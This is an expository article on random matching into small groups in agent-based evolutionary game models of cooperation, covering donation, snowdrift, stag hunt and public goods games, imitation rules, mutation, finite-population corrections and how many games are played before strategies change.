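# Random matching into small groups in agent-based models of cooperation

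## How a random-matching model of cooperation works

Random matching into small groups is a modelling device in evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread when individuals who do well leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Each agent in the population has a strategy. Cooperators give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, and defectors do not. The model randomly sorts agents into pairs or small groups, and the members of each group play a game that determines their payoffs. Afterwards, agents tend to copy someone who earned more, and occasionally an agent switches strategy at random. Over many rounds, the population settles into a long-run mix of cooperators and defectors that depends on how the groups form.

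In a model with random matching into small groups, each agent interacts with only a few others, who are drawn at random each time groups form. On a fixed network, each agent also interacts with only a few others, but they are the same neighbours every round. In a fully mixed population, any agent may meet any other, and in the standard version each agent earns the average payoff against the whole population.

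The approach goes back to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who in the 1970s replaced the calculating players of classical game theory with populations and equated payoff with reproductive success. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two interpretations of the resulting mathematics. In the biological interpretation, genes encode strategies and successful types have more offspring. In the cultural interpretation, people copy what works for others, which takes far less thought than working out the best move. The models below follow the cultural interpretation.

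### Four games

Three of the standard games have two players, and four payoffs define each game: R for mutual cooperation, S for cooperating with a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator, and P for mutual defection.

In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) gives the example of two people who can each keep $1,000 or send it to the other, who then receives $2,000. Each does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does, but both do better if both send it than if both keep it. Any game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

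In the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma, two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and shovelling costs c, which they split if both shovel. If one driver stays in the car, the other still does better to shovel, because b − c is better than staying stuck. In the stag hunt, by contrast, the best move is to match the partner's choice. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, values a shared stag at 10 units and a hare at 3, so two stag hunters get 5 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

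| Game | R | S | T | P | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 2, c = 1) | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 | b = 2 | 0 | T > R > P > S |
| Snowdrift game (b = 4, c = 2) | b − c/2 = 3 | b − c = 2 | b = 4 | 0 | T > R > S > P |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | R > T ≥ P > S |

The fourth game takes any number of players. In the linear public goods game each of n group members may pay c into a common pot. A multiplier r enlarges the pot, and all n members split it equally, whether they paid or not. In a group with j cooperators,

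a defector earns rcj/n, and a cooperator earns rcj/n − c.

Each contribution returns rc/n to the person who made it. If r is smaller than n, this return is less than c, so contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff. If r is also larger than 1, a group of contributors still does better than a group of defectors. With n = 2, the game is a donation game with benefit rc/2 and cost c − rc/2.

### The algorithm

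A bare version of the model, for N agents in groups of n, runs as follows.

1. Give each agent a strategy, so that a share x of the population cooperates.
2. Shuffle the population and cut it into groups of n.
3. Let every group play the game, and record each agent's payoff. If agents are to play k games before anyone changes strategy, reshuffle and play again until they have, then average the payoffs.
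4. Pick one agent at random to revise its strategy and another at random as its role model. Compare their payoffs.
5. Let the revising agent copy the role model with a probability that depends on the two payoffs.
6. With a small probability μ, let the revising agent ignore payoffs and take a strategy at random instead. This is mutation.
7. Return to step 2.

Many modellers let several agents revise their strategies in the same round, which can cause errors if the agents switch one at a time. The textbook chapter *Our very first model* describes how, if one agent switches strategy and a second agent then looks at it, the second sees the new strategy with the payoff that the old one earned. Having all revising agents decide first and then switch together avoids this. In the same chapter, each agent draws its own random opponent, and the opponent does not record the result. Pairing all the agents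 so that both partners keep their payoffs gives a slightly different spread of payoffs, especially in small populations.

The chapter's test case has 100 agents who play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 against one random opponent per round. Each agent has a one-in-ten chance of revising its strategy, copies only someone who earned more, and never mutates. Nearly every run ends quickly with everyone defecting. The population could reach full cooperation from any state with at least two cooperators, since two cooperators may happen to meet and earn more than the defectors who compare payoffs with them, but this is very unlikely.

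### Imitation and the strength of selection

Step 5 needs a rule. A common one is pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, which modellers borrowed from statistical physics. The revising agent copies the role model with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

The parameter β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and p is always one half, so strategies become more or less common only by chance. As β grows, p approaches 1 whenever the role model earned more and 0 whenever it earned less. If the role model earned one unit more, the agent copies it with probability 0.52 at β = 0.1, with probability 0.73 at β = 1, and almost certainly at β = 10. At moderate β, agents quite often copy someone who earned less, which Traulsen and Hauert stress as a feature of this whole family of rules.

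In the limit of very large β, only the order of the payoffs matters, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 10. At small β, the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the lead. This difference matters when payoffs vary from one draw of the groups to the next, because a rule that depends only on which payoff is higher ignores the size of a lucky win.

### Very large populations: the replicator equation

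Suppose now that the population is so large that chance evens out, and that every agent earns the expected payoff of its strategy. The probability that the revising agent is a cooperator and its role model a defector is x(1 − x). The probability of the reverse is also x(1 − x). The share of cooperators can therefore move only if one kind of agent copies the other more readily. When the difference in readiness is proportional to the difference in payoff, the result is the replicator equation,

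dx/dt = x(1 − x)(πC − πD),

where πC and πD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and a constant factor for the speed is left out. In words, a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. The Fermi rule leads to this equation when selection is weak. Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, arrived at it from a different direction. He looked for the best way to learn from one other person's result after a random match, and found that an agent should copy better performers with a probability proportional to how much better they did. A large population of such agents follows the replicator equation, at least in the short run.

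For the four games the equation gives these results:

- In the donation game πC − πD is always −c, so cooperators disappear. With c = 1, a population that starts half cooperative is down to 0.7% after five units of time.
- In the snowdrift game with the payoffs in the table, cooperators settle at two thirds. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, give the general value as 1 − c/(2b − c).
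- In the stag hunt there is a tipping point at 60% stag hunters. Above it everyone ends up hunting stag, and below it everyone hunts hare.
- In the public goods game cooperators die out if r < n and take over if r > n.

The benefit b drops out of the first result. Imitation under the Fermi rule depends only on payoff differences, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that parameters absent from the difference therefore have no effect on imitation. In a very large, fully mixed population, doubling b raises everyone's payoff but does not change how fast cooperation declines.

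Simulations have finitely many agents, so their results fluctuate around what the equation predicts. In *An Introduction to ABED*, a paper on their simulation software, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2018) measured these fluctuations in a hawk-dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. Each agent met one random opponent per round, and the predicted share of each strategy was one half. The standard deviation around that share was 0.113 with 20 agents, 0.037 with 200 and 0.011 with 2,000, close to the theoretical value of 1/(2√N), where N is the number of agents.

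The replicator equation also describes only one family of learning rules. *Mean Dynamics*, the closing chapter of the textbook, has 1,000 agents play a game in which two players earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. At the start, 30% choose B. If agents copy better earners in proportion to the payoff gap, the population follows the replicator equation. B then spreads only if more than a third of agents choose it, so everyone ends up at A. If revising agents instead try both strategies once against random opponents and keep the one that did better, everyone ends up at B. Both rules are sensible and move agents towards higher payoffs. A result that rests on the replicator equation alone, or on any single imitation rule, is therefore weak evidence about evolution in general.

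### Mutation and the long run

Without mutation, a finite population that learns only by imitation eventually reaches a state where all agents share one strategy, and it stays there because there is nothing else to copy. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) adds mutation for this reason. With mutation, the population can always leave a uniform state. It then has a stationary distribution, which is the fraction of time it spends in each state in the long run, whatever state it started from.

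In a small example of such a distribution, 12 agents play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, each against all the others. Mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of all cooperators or all defectors. A formula in Traulsen and Hauert implies that one defector among cooperators is e^(β[(N − 1)c + b]) times as likely to take over as one cooperator among defectors. With β = 0.1 that factor is about 3.7, and the population spends 79% of its time in full defection and 21% in full cooperation. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 665, and the population spends only 0.15% of its time in full cooperation. With β = 0 it spends half its time in each state. One half is therefore a natural benchmark, and *When groups attract* (2026), a study of public goods games, counts cooperation as favoured when its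 share in the stationary distribution exceeds one half.

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it stays positive in the limit as the mutation rate goes to zero. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) defines this for a population of fixed, finite size, first finding the stationary distribution for a given mutation rate and only then letting the rate go to zero. The order matters because the result can differ for a fixed mutation rate and a very large population, which may almost never be in any single exact state, including the stochastically stable one.

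Stochastic stability is most useful when agents never copy a lower earner. In the previous example, with weak selection, both uniform states keep a positive share, so the test does not separate them. When only mutations can push the population against the payoffs, the test becomes a matter of counting mutations. By Miękisz's rule for two uniform states, the second is stochastically stable if it takes fewer simultaneous mutations to get from the first to the second than to get back. In a stag hunt, where either convention can sustain itself, this count determines which one lasts, a problem economists call equilibrium selection.

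### One round by hand

Twelve agents, six of them cooperators, play a public goods game in three groups of four. Each cooperator contributes c = 1 unit, which is multiplied by r = 2 and split equally among all four group members, so each member receives half a unit.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | none present |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
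| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | none present | 0 |

If the shuffle produces groups with 3, 2 and 1 cooperators, the six cooperators earn 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 − 0.5 = 1 unit, an average of 0.17. The six defectors earn 1.5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5 units, an average of 0.83. If the next shuffle produces groups with 4, 2 and 0 cooperators, the cooperators earn 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 4 units, an average of 0.67, and the defectors earn 2 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2 units, an average of 0.33.

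No agent changes strategy between the two shuffles, and the total is 6 units both times, but the units are divided differently, which changes which strategy is worth copying. One of the cooperators can be compared with one of the defectors in 36 ways. After the first shuffle, the defector earns more in 27 of these comparisons and the same in 9, so an agent who copies only higher earners can never switch to cooperation. After the second, the cooperator earns more in 16, less in 4 and the same in 16.

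Of all the ways to spread six cooperators over three groups of four, 62% give the 3-2-1 split and 4% give the 4-2-0 split. Defectors earn more than cooperators in 86% of all draws and the same in another 10%, and they also earn more on average over all draws. Cooperators earn more only in the 4-2-0 split. Matching noise is the gap between what the strategies earn in a particular draw and what they earn on average over all draws. The model's results depend heavily on whether agents imitate each other before or after this noise has averaged out.

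### The choices in forming groups

The modeller therefore decides how many games agents play before imitating one another. If agents compare payoffs after a single shuffle, the occasional 4-2-0 split can lead some to switch to cooperation. If they first play a hundred games in fresh groups, averaging removes most of that effect. Izquierdo and colleagues let users of their software either match every agent with all the others or set the number of opponents. They note that limited matching can produce strikingly different behaviour from complete matching, which most of the literature assumes.

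The modeller must also decide who may copy whom. The 4-2-0 split favours cooperators only if agents can copy anyone in the population. In the one mixed group, the two defectors earn 1 each and the two cooperators earn nothing. Each of the other two groups contains only one strategy, so an agent restricted to copying groupmates could switch only from cooperation to defection. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, treat this choice separately from how groups are sampled, and say that the right answer to each depends on the system being modelled. For a yeast colony, it would depend on how the cells are arranged and how fast the relevant chemical reactions happen.

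Group size affects both the payoffs and the mix of agents in each group. With r = 2, a contributor in a pair gets the whole unit back, while one in a group of four gets half of it. Small groups are also lopsided more often, since a random pair frequently holds two agents of the same kind but a random group of twenty is hardly ever all one kind. The algorithm above breaks up the groups after each game, but a modeller can also keep them together through several rounds of play and imitation before mixing everyone again, which gives an all-cooperator group more time to earn high payoffs.

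The last choice is whether the draw is fair. The usual measure of bias is assortment, the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector does. In the 3-2-1 split, a cooperator's groupmates are cooperators 44% of the time and a defector's are cooperators 56% of the time, so assortment is −0.11. In the 4-2-0 split, the figures are 78% and 22%, and assortment is +0.56. A split like that is rare under random matching, but a rule that tends to group similar strategies together can produce it round after round.

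## When random groups give the same result as a fully mixed population

Randomly matching agents into small groups need not affect the long-run mix of strategies. In a very large population, and under conditions that many models meet, the average payoff gap between cooperators and defectors is the same in random groups as in a fully mixed population. The linear public goods game is the simplest example of why this equivalence holds and when it fails.

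### Why cooperators and defectors expect the same partners

Take an infinite population in which a share x cooperates, and draw n − 1 co-players for one agent. Each co-player cooperates with probability x, whatever the others do. The probability that exactly i of them cooperate therefore follows the binomial distribution,

P(i) = [(n − 1)! / (i! (n − 1 − i)!)] × x^i × (1 − x)^(n − 1 − i).

The agent's own strategy does not appear in this formula. A cooperator and a defector face the same odds of meeting any given set of co-players, and both expect (n − 1)x cooperators among them. With groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, the possibilities are these:

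| Cooperators among the four co-players | Probability | A defector earns | A cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Defectors earn 1.2 on average and cooperators 0.8. The cooperator is 0.4 behind in every row, because it pays 1 and gets back only 0.6 from its own contribution. A different x would change the probabilities but not the 0.4. In general,

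πC − πD = rc/n − c = c(r/n − 1).

The gap changes sign at r = n, just as it does in a fully mixed population. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, gives the same threshold for groups chosen uniformly at random.

Defectors' average advantage over cooperators across the population is smaller than their advantage inside any one group. A defector always earns c more than a cooperator in the same group, even when r exceeds n. With c = 1, r = 6 and groups of five, cooperators earn 1 less than the defectors in their own group but 0.2 more than defectors on average across the population. This happens because a cooperator's group contains, on average, one more cooperator than a defector's group, the cooperator itself, which gets back 1.2 from its own contribution. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, identify this as a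 case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

A linear public goods game in a group of n is equivalent to n − 1 donation games, one with each co-player. In the example, a cooperator gives each of its four co-players 0.6 at a cost to itself of 0.1 per game. An agent's payoff then depends only on how many cooperators it meets, not on how they are spread over its games. If the multiplier varied with the number of contributors, the gap would generally depend on x.

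### Why the number of games drops out

Suppose each agent plays k games with fresh partners and averages its payoffs. In the example, a defector's average payoff has a standard deviation of 0.6 when k = 1 and 0.06 when k = 100. The expected payoff is 1.2 in both cases. Hauert and Miękisz conclude that k affects only the spread of payoffs among agents with the same strategy, and that in an infinite population this spread has no effect on the dynamics.

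The conclusion requires an infinite population, because only an infinite population has lucky and unlucky agents in exactly their expected proportions. It also requires agents either to compare average payoffs or to copy others with a probability that is linear in the payoff difference.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, shows why a linear rule is enough. In his model each agent plays only one game, so payoffs are not averaged. The revising agent copies its role model only if the role model earned more, with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible difference. Suppose a defector happens to earn 2 units more than a cooperator in one pair, and a cooperator happens to earn 2 units more than a defector in another. The first pair pushes the population towards defection as strongly as the second pushes it towards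 cooperation. Over all pairs, these chance differences cancel and only the difference between the average payoffs remains, which gives the replicator equation.

Under the Fermi rule, lucky wins do not cancel in this way, because large leads count for less than their size. If agents compare the results of only a few games, matching noise can then affect the outcome. If they average their payoffs first, the Fermi rule is harmless. Hauert and McAvoy derive the equation for that case,

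dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(πC − πD)/2).

The function tanh always has the same sign as its input, so the population moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation, though at a different speed, and comes to rest at the same points.

The last condition is that the groups in which an agent earns its payoff and the agents it competes with are both unbiased samples of the population, uncorrelated with each other. Perc and colleagues state this condition for fully mixed populations in general. It fails if agents compare themselves with the partners they have just played, and then k matters again.

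### The correction for finite populations

In a finite population, an agent cannot be its own partner. If X of the N agents cooperate, a cooperator draws its co-players from N − 1 others, of whom X − 1 cooperate. A defector also draws from N − 1 others, but X of them cooperate. The cooperator therefore expects (n − 1)/(N − 1) fewer cooperating co-players, each worth rc/n, and the gap becomes

πC − πD = rc/n − c − (rc/n)(n − 1)/(N − 1) = c[(r/n)(N − n)/(N − 1) − 1].

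Cooperators earn more on average only if r exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n). For groups of five the correction is large in small populations and soon fades:

| Population size N | Threshold for r | Payoff gap at r = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | −0.67 |
| 20 | 6.33 | −0.53 |
| 100 | 5.21 | −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | −0.40 |
| infinite | 5 | −0.40 |

A fair draw from a finite population of N agents has a slightly negative expected assortment, −1/(N − 1). For the twelve agents in the earlier example, this is −0.09.

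The same correction applies to the donation game. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) gives the gap as −(c + b/(N − 1)). The benefit b has no effect on the gap in an infinite population, but it widens the gap in a finite one because a cooperator never receives its own gift. With 12 agents, b = 2 and c = 1, cooperators are 1.18 behind defectors, compared with 1 in an infinite population.

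The penalty grows with group size, and when the group is the whole population, it cancels the return on an agent's own contribution. Hauert and McAvoy point out the odd consequence that imitation can favor spite, in which an agent gives up some payoff to make others lose more. Suppose the population is a single group of five and r = 10. An agent that starts contributing gives up 1 and gets back 2, so it gains 1, and the other four gain 2 each. But every defector still earns 1 more than every contributor, so agents who copy higher earners stop contributing. Each one that stops lowers its own payoff by 1 and everyone else's by 2.

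*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) studies agents who compare their payoff with what they would earn by switching strategies, rather than with other agents' payoffs. For them, the threshold is r equal to group size, even when the group is the whole population. The finite-population penalty therefore comes from comparing payoffs with other agents, and replacing imitation with introspection removes it.

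The procedure for drawing groups makes no further difference to average payoffs. Hauert and McAvoy compare groups drawn uniformly at random with a scheme in which each agent hosts one game and invites n − 1 random others. In the second scheme, an agent plays n games on average, one as host and n − 1 as guest, which multiplies its total payoff by n and changes nothing else. Under the Fermi rule, adding up these payoffs instead of averaging them has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength by n.

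### Whether a large population behaves like an infinite one

As the table suggests, the infinite model reliably predicts at least the direction of selection in the linear public goods game once N reaches a few hundred. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) shows that other games can behave differently.

The model is an n-player snowdrift game in which agents choose how much to contribute, not just whether to contribute. Everyone in a group receives a benefit that depends on the total contribution, and each agent bears a cost that depends on its own. Random groups form without replacement, and agents play many games before strategies change, so only average payoffs affect those changes. The factor (N − n)/(N − 1) appears again, multiplying the benefit an agent gets from contributing slightly more.

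In an infinite population, a strategy resists invasion if a rare mutant with a slightly different contribution earns less than the residents. The mutant's descendants die out before they are numerous enough to affect anyone else's payoff. In a finite population, a mutant can multiply by luck, and its relative payoff may improve as it becomes more common. Testing a strategy in a population of N individuals therefore also requires checking whether a single mutant's probability of taking over exceeds 1/N, the probability for a mutant whose strategy makes no difference to payoffs.

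Molina and Earn prove that for every population size there are games that pass the first test and fail the second. One of their examples has 200 agents in groups of five, with a benefit equal to the square of the group's total contribution. The infinite model has a stable contribution of 0.2506, and the corresponding value for 200 agents is 0.2571. A lone mutant close to that value does worse than the residents. By their formulas, however, two mutants do better than the residents, and their advantage grows as they spread. In simulations with ten million runs for each mutant strategy, such mutants also take over more often than 1 time in 200.

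For some games, however large the population, the result also depends on the selection process, which is the rule that turns payoff differences into changes in the number of individuals using each strategy. But according to Molina and Earn, the infinite model is reliable for small mutations in a large enough population if, at the stable contribution, the curvature of the cost exceeds 2n − 1 times the curvature of the benefit. This always holds if additional contributions bring diminishing benefits and increasing marginal costs. There is no general rule for how large the population must be.

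This problem cannot arise in the linear public goods game with two strategies. The payoff gap between cooperators and defectors does not depend on how many agents cooperate, so a mutant strategy's relative payoff does not improve as it spreads.

### Rare mutation: 27% cooperation without an advantage

A simulation can still show a good deal of cooperation when r is well below the threshold. For example, suppose 20 agents play in groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, and compare average payoffs using the Fermi rule. Mutation is as rare as in the earlier donation-game example. The time the population spends in full cooperation can be calculated in four steps.

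1. The payoff gap is (3/5)(15/19) − 1 = −10/19, or about −0.53, for any number of cooperators.
2. Under the Fermi rule, the number of cooperators is e^(0.1 × 10/19) = 1.054 times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one.
3. Traulsen and Hauert show that multiplying this ratio over all 19 mixed states gives the ratio of the two takeover probabilities. Since 1.054^19 is e, one defector among cooperators is 2.72 times as likely to take over as one cooperator among defectors.
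4. In the long run, the population must switch from full defection to full cooperation as often as it switches back. It therefore spends 2.72 times as long in full defection, and the share of time in full cooperation is 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 27%.

A lone cooperator takes over 2.9% of the time, and a lone defector 7.9%. Without selection, either would take over 5% of the time. Selection works against cooperators at every step, but at β = 0.1 it is too weak to outweigh chance in such a small population. It reduces the 50% that drift alone would produce to 27%.

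The share of time in full cooperation falls to 0.7% under stronger selection (β = 0.5), and to 1.5% with β at 0.1 and a larger population of 100 agents. If cooperation had an advantage, its share would rise as payoffs came to matter more. For the share to exceed one half with 20 agents, r must be above 6.33, the threshold from the table. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) covers the same limit with multipliers that vary, and only the multiplier in a fully cooperative group affects the result.

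How rare mutation must be depends on the population size and the game. Hauert and McAvoy use the condition that μN² is far below 1, because without selection a mutant that eventually takes over needs about N² updates to do so. For 20 agents, this means a rate well below 0.0025 per update. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites a looser bound of 1/(N ln N), which is about 0.017 for 20 agents. Games in which the two strategies sustain each other, such as the snowdrift game, need far rarer mutation because the population can stay mixed for a very long time. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives a bound of order e^(−N)/√N for these games. For 20 agents, this is less than one in a billion, which few simulations could run long enough to satisfy.

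### Frequent mutation: cooperators who keep reappearing

When new mutants appear before earlier ones have died out or taken over, the population stays mixed. In a large population, the balance between selection and mutation is approximately

0 = s x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x),

where s is the payoff advantage of cooperation scaled by the strength of selection. The first term is the replicator equation. In the second, a share μ(1 − x) of agents switches spontaneously from defection to cooperation and a share μx switches the other way. Hauert and McAvoy's version multiplies the first term by 1 − μ, which changes the results below by about one percentage point at most.

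In an infinite population with r = 3, groups of five and averaged payoffs, s = −0.1 corresponds to a Fermi selection strength of about β = 0.5. The equation then becomes

0.1x² − (0.1 + 2μ)x + μ = 0.

| Mutation rate μ | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 38% |

Here a mutation always switches an agent to the other strategy. In the algorithm described earlier, a mutating agent picks one of the two strategies at random, so half of the mutations change nothing, and the mutation rates would have to be twice as high to have the same effect.

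Cooperators are at a disadvantage in all three rows. At μ = 0.1, imitation removes cooperators at a rate of 0.1 × 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.024 per unit of time, and mutation replaces them at the same rate. If mutation stopped, they would disappear. As long as s is negative, mutation cannot raise their share to one half, because at x = 1/2 the two directions of mutation cancel and selection still lowers the share.

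The benchmark of one half therefore still applies when mutation is frequent, as long as it is unbiased. If the share of cooperators is below one half, selection is working against them, however many remain. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and Ohtsuki, 2008) uses the general form of this benchmark, which is one divided by the number of strategies. It derives conditions for a strategy's average share to exceed that benchmark at any mutation rate when selection is weak.

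Biased mutation changes the benchmark, which is the share of cooperators expected without selection. In the introspection model, the long-run probability that a player cooperates is p = φ(1 − μ0 − μ1) + μ0, where φ is the probability that selection alone would produce, μ0 is the rate of mutation towards cooperation and μ1 is the rate towards defection. Without selection, φ is one half. If μ0 is 0.1 and μ1 is 0.3, p is 40%, so a 45% share of cooperators would be a sign that selection favours cooperation.

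### Exploration rates in public goods games

A mutation rate of 10% is implausible for genes but perhaps not for cultural evolution, in which people sometimes switch strategies at random. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) call this switching exploration and argue that its rate may well exceed 10%. They cite compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, in which about 20% of players cooperate although defection pays more.

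That is weak evidence for a particular rate. People may contribute because they care about the group or expect others to contribute, but in a model with only imitation and exploration, all of this counts as exploration. The implied rate is also very high. If agents always copy a higher earner and an exploring agent picks either strategy at random, about 35% of updates must be exploration to keep 20% of a large population cooperating.

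*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* provides more direct evidence. It counts a mutation whenever a player switched strategy after a round in which all four neighbours had used the player's own strategy. Imitation cannot explain these switches, because no neighbour had a different strategy to copy. They were common at first and became rarer over time, but their rate remained substantial, and the pattern was similar whether or not the players had a fixed spatial arrangement. Some may still have been deliberate, since a player surrounded by four cooperators has an obvious reason to try defecting. If so, human exploration is neither random nor unbiased, and one half is the wrong benchmark for it.

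Traulsen and colleagues also ran simulations, drawing groups of five from 100 agents with r = 3. When agents could only cooperate or defect, defectors were the majority at every exploration rate μ. Cooperators never disappeared, because exploration alone keeps the average share of each of the two strategies at μ/2 or higher.

The result changed when the same simulation included punishers, who contribute and give up 0.3 of their own payoff to reduce a defector's by 1. Defectors still prevailed at low exploration rates, but ordinary cooperators became the most common type at high rates. Exploration kept some punishers in the population, the punishers kept defectors' payoffs low, and cooperators benefited without giving up any payoff to punish. As the most common of three strategies, cooperators held more than a third of the population, which is more than exploration alone would give them, so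 selection favoured them in this case.

*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) found almost universal defection at low mutation rates and a majority of cooperators and punishers at high ones. Both of these strategies contribute, and the model has only three, so mutation alone would make about two thirds of the population contributors. A bare majority would fall below that benchmark.

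Results with punishment also depend on which strategies can mutate into which others. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the usual assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. Plausible alternatives led to less cooperation, both in a public goods game with punishment and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

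Repeated games are the clearest case of mutation helping selection to favour cooperation. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), agents can respond to what a partner did before. When every update is a mutation, the cooperation rate is one half. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation drops almost to zero, jumps to nearly 100% at a mutation rate of around 0.01, and then declines again. Random switching alone cannot produce a cooperation rate that high. Here mutation maintains a variety of ways of responding to a partner, and selection among them produces the cooperation.

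## How many games are played before strategies change

The matching noise that put cooperators ahead in the 4-2-0 split of twelve agents averages out if agents play enough games before anyone changes strategy. The number of games needed depends on the rule that turns payoffs into strategy changes, and is surprisingly small for some rules.

### Pairs, games and rounds

Papers measure the amount of play between strategy changes in three ways that are easy to confuse: the number of pairs that play in the whole population (m), the number of games each agent plays (k), and the number of full rounds, in which every agent plays exactly one game. If a model draws m random pairs from N agents, each agent plays 2m/N games on average. With 100 pairs, each agent plays an average of 20 games in a population of 10, but only 0.02 games in a population of 10,000.

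Random pairs also leave some agents out. In a population of 100:

| Play between strategy changes | Pairs (m) | Games per agent (k) | Agents who do not play |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 1 | 0.02 on average | 98 |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 0.2 on average | about 82 |
| Fifty random pairs | 50 | 1 on average | about 36 |
| One full round | 50 | exactly 1 | none |
| A hundred random pairs | 100 | 2 on average | about 13 |
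| Everyone meets everyone | 4,950 | 99 | none |

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses m for the number of partners each agent picks. Others may also pick it, so each agent plays 2m games on average, and m = 1 in that paper corresponds to k = 2 here.

### Why luck cancels under some rules and not others

Under the linear rule that Fontanari studied, good and bad luck cancel in a large population. Under any other rule, one has to average the rule's response over all combinations of lucky and unlucky agents. For the Fermi rule this gives

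dx/dt = x(1 − x) × average of tanh(β(cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)/2).

If agents first average their own payoffs over many games, the averaging takes place inside the tanh. The order of averaging and applying the tanh matters because tanh flattens out for large differences.

In the snowdrift game from the first table, with R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0, the number of games played before strategies change affects how many agents end up cooperating. If each agent plays one game and copies any role model who earned more, a defector who met a cooperator has 4, more than any cooperator, while one who met another defector has 0, less than any cooperator. Cooperators therefore increase when they are less than half the population and decrease when they are more than half, so their share settles at one half. With averaged payoffs it settles at two thirds. The share is lower after a single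 game because the rule ignores the size of payoff differences, and cooperators earn 2 or 3 more than the defectors they beat but only 1 or 2 less than the defectors who beat them.

In the stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3, the same rule lowers the tipping point from 60% to 50%, which helps the stag hunters. More games do not bring either result steadily closer to its usual value:

| Games per agent (k) | Snowdrift: long-run share of cooperators | Stag hunt: tipping point |
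|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% |
| very many | 67% | 60% |

The last column jumps because only a few averages are possible. With two games, a stag hunter who finds a partner once averages 2.5, less than a hare hunter's 3, so it must find a partner in both games to do better. With three games, finding a partner twice is enough, since the average is then 3.33.

Even where luck cancels out on average, it still makes the mix of strategies in a finite population fluctuate. Fontanari gives the example of a majority-vote game in which every player has the same average payoff. Nobody would switch strategies if players compared average payoffs, but the mix keeps changing when they compare the results of single games.

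### Selection after a single pair

*Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) studies the effect of m with a different update rule, the Moran process, which is a standard model of reproduction in a population of constant size. In each cycle, m random pairs play and add up their payoffs. The model then picks one agent to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen agent. All payoffs return to zero before the next cycle. In a social setting, the replaced agent can stand for someone who adopts another person's strategy.

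The model had 100 agents, and m varied from 1 to infinity. Without mutation, all agents always end up with the same strategy, so the probability that cooperators take over was calculated for each starting number of cooperators. The games included the familiar dilemmas and the Harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Result with very many pairs | Result with few pairs |
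|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | Cooperators take over from almost any start | At m = 1, defectors take over from almost any start |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | The tipping point is at 49% cooperators | The tipping point rises, and at m = 1 only defection attracts the population |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | Cooperators stay near 19% for a very long time | At m = 5, coexistence is gone and the population drifts to full defection |

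In the prisoner's dilemma, small m strengthens defection, which wins anyway.

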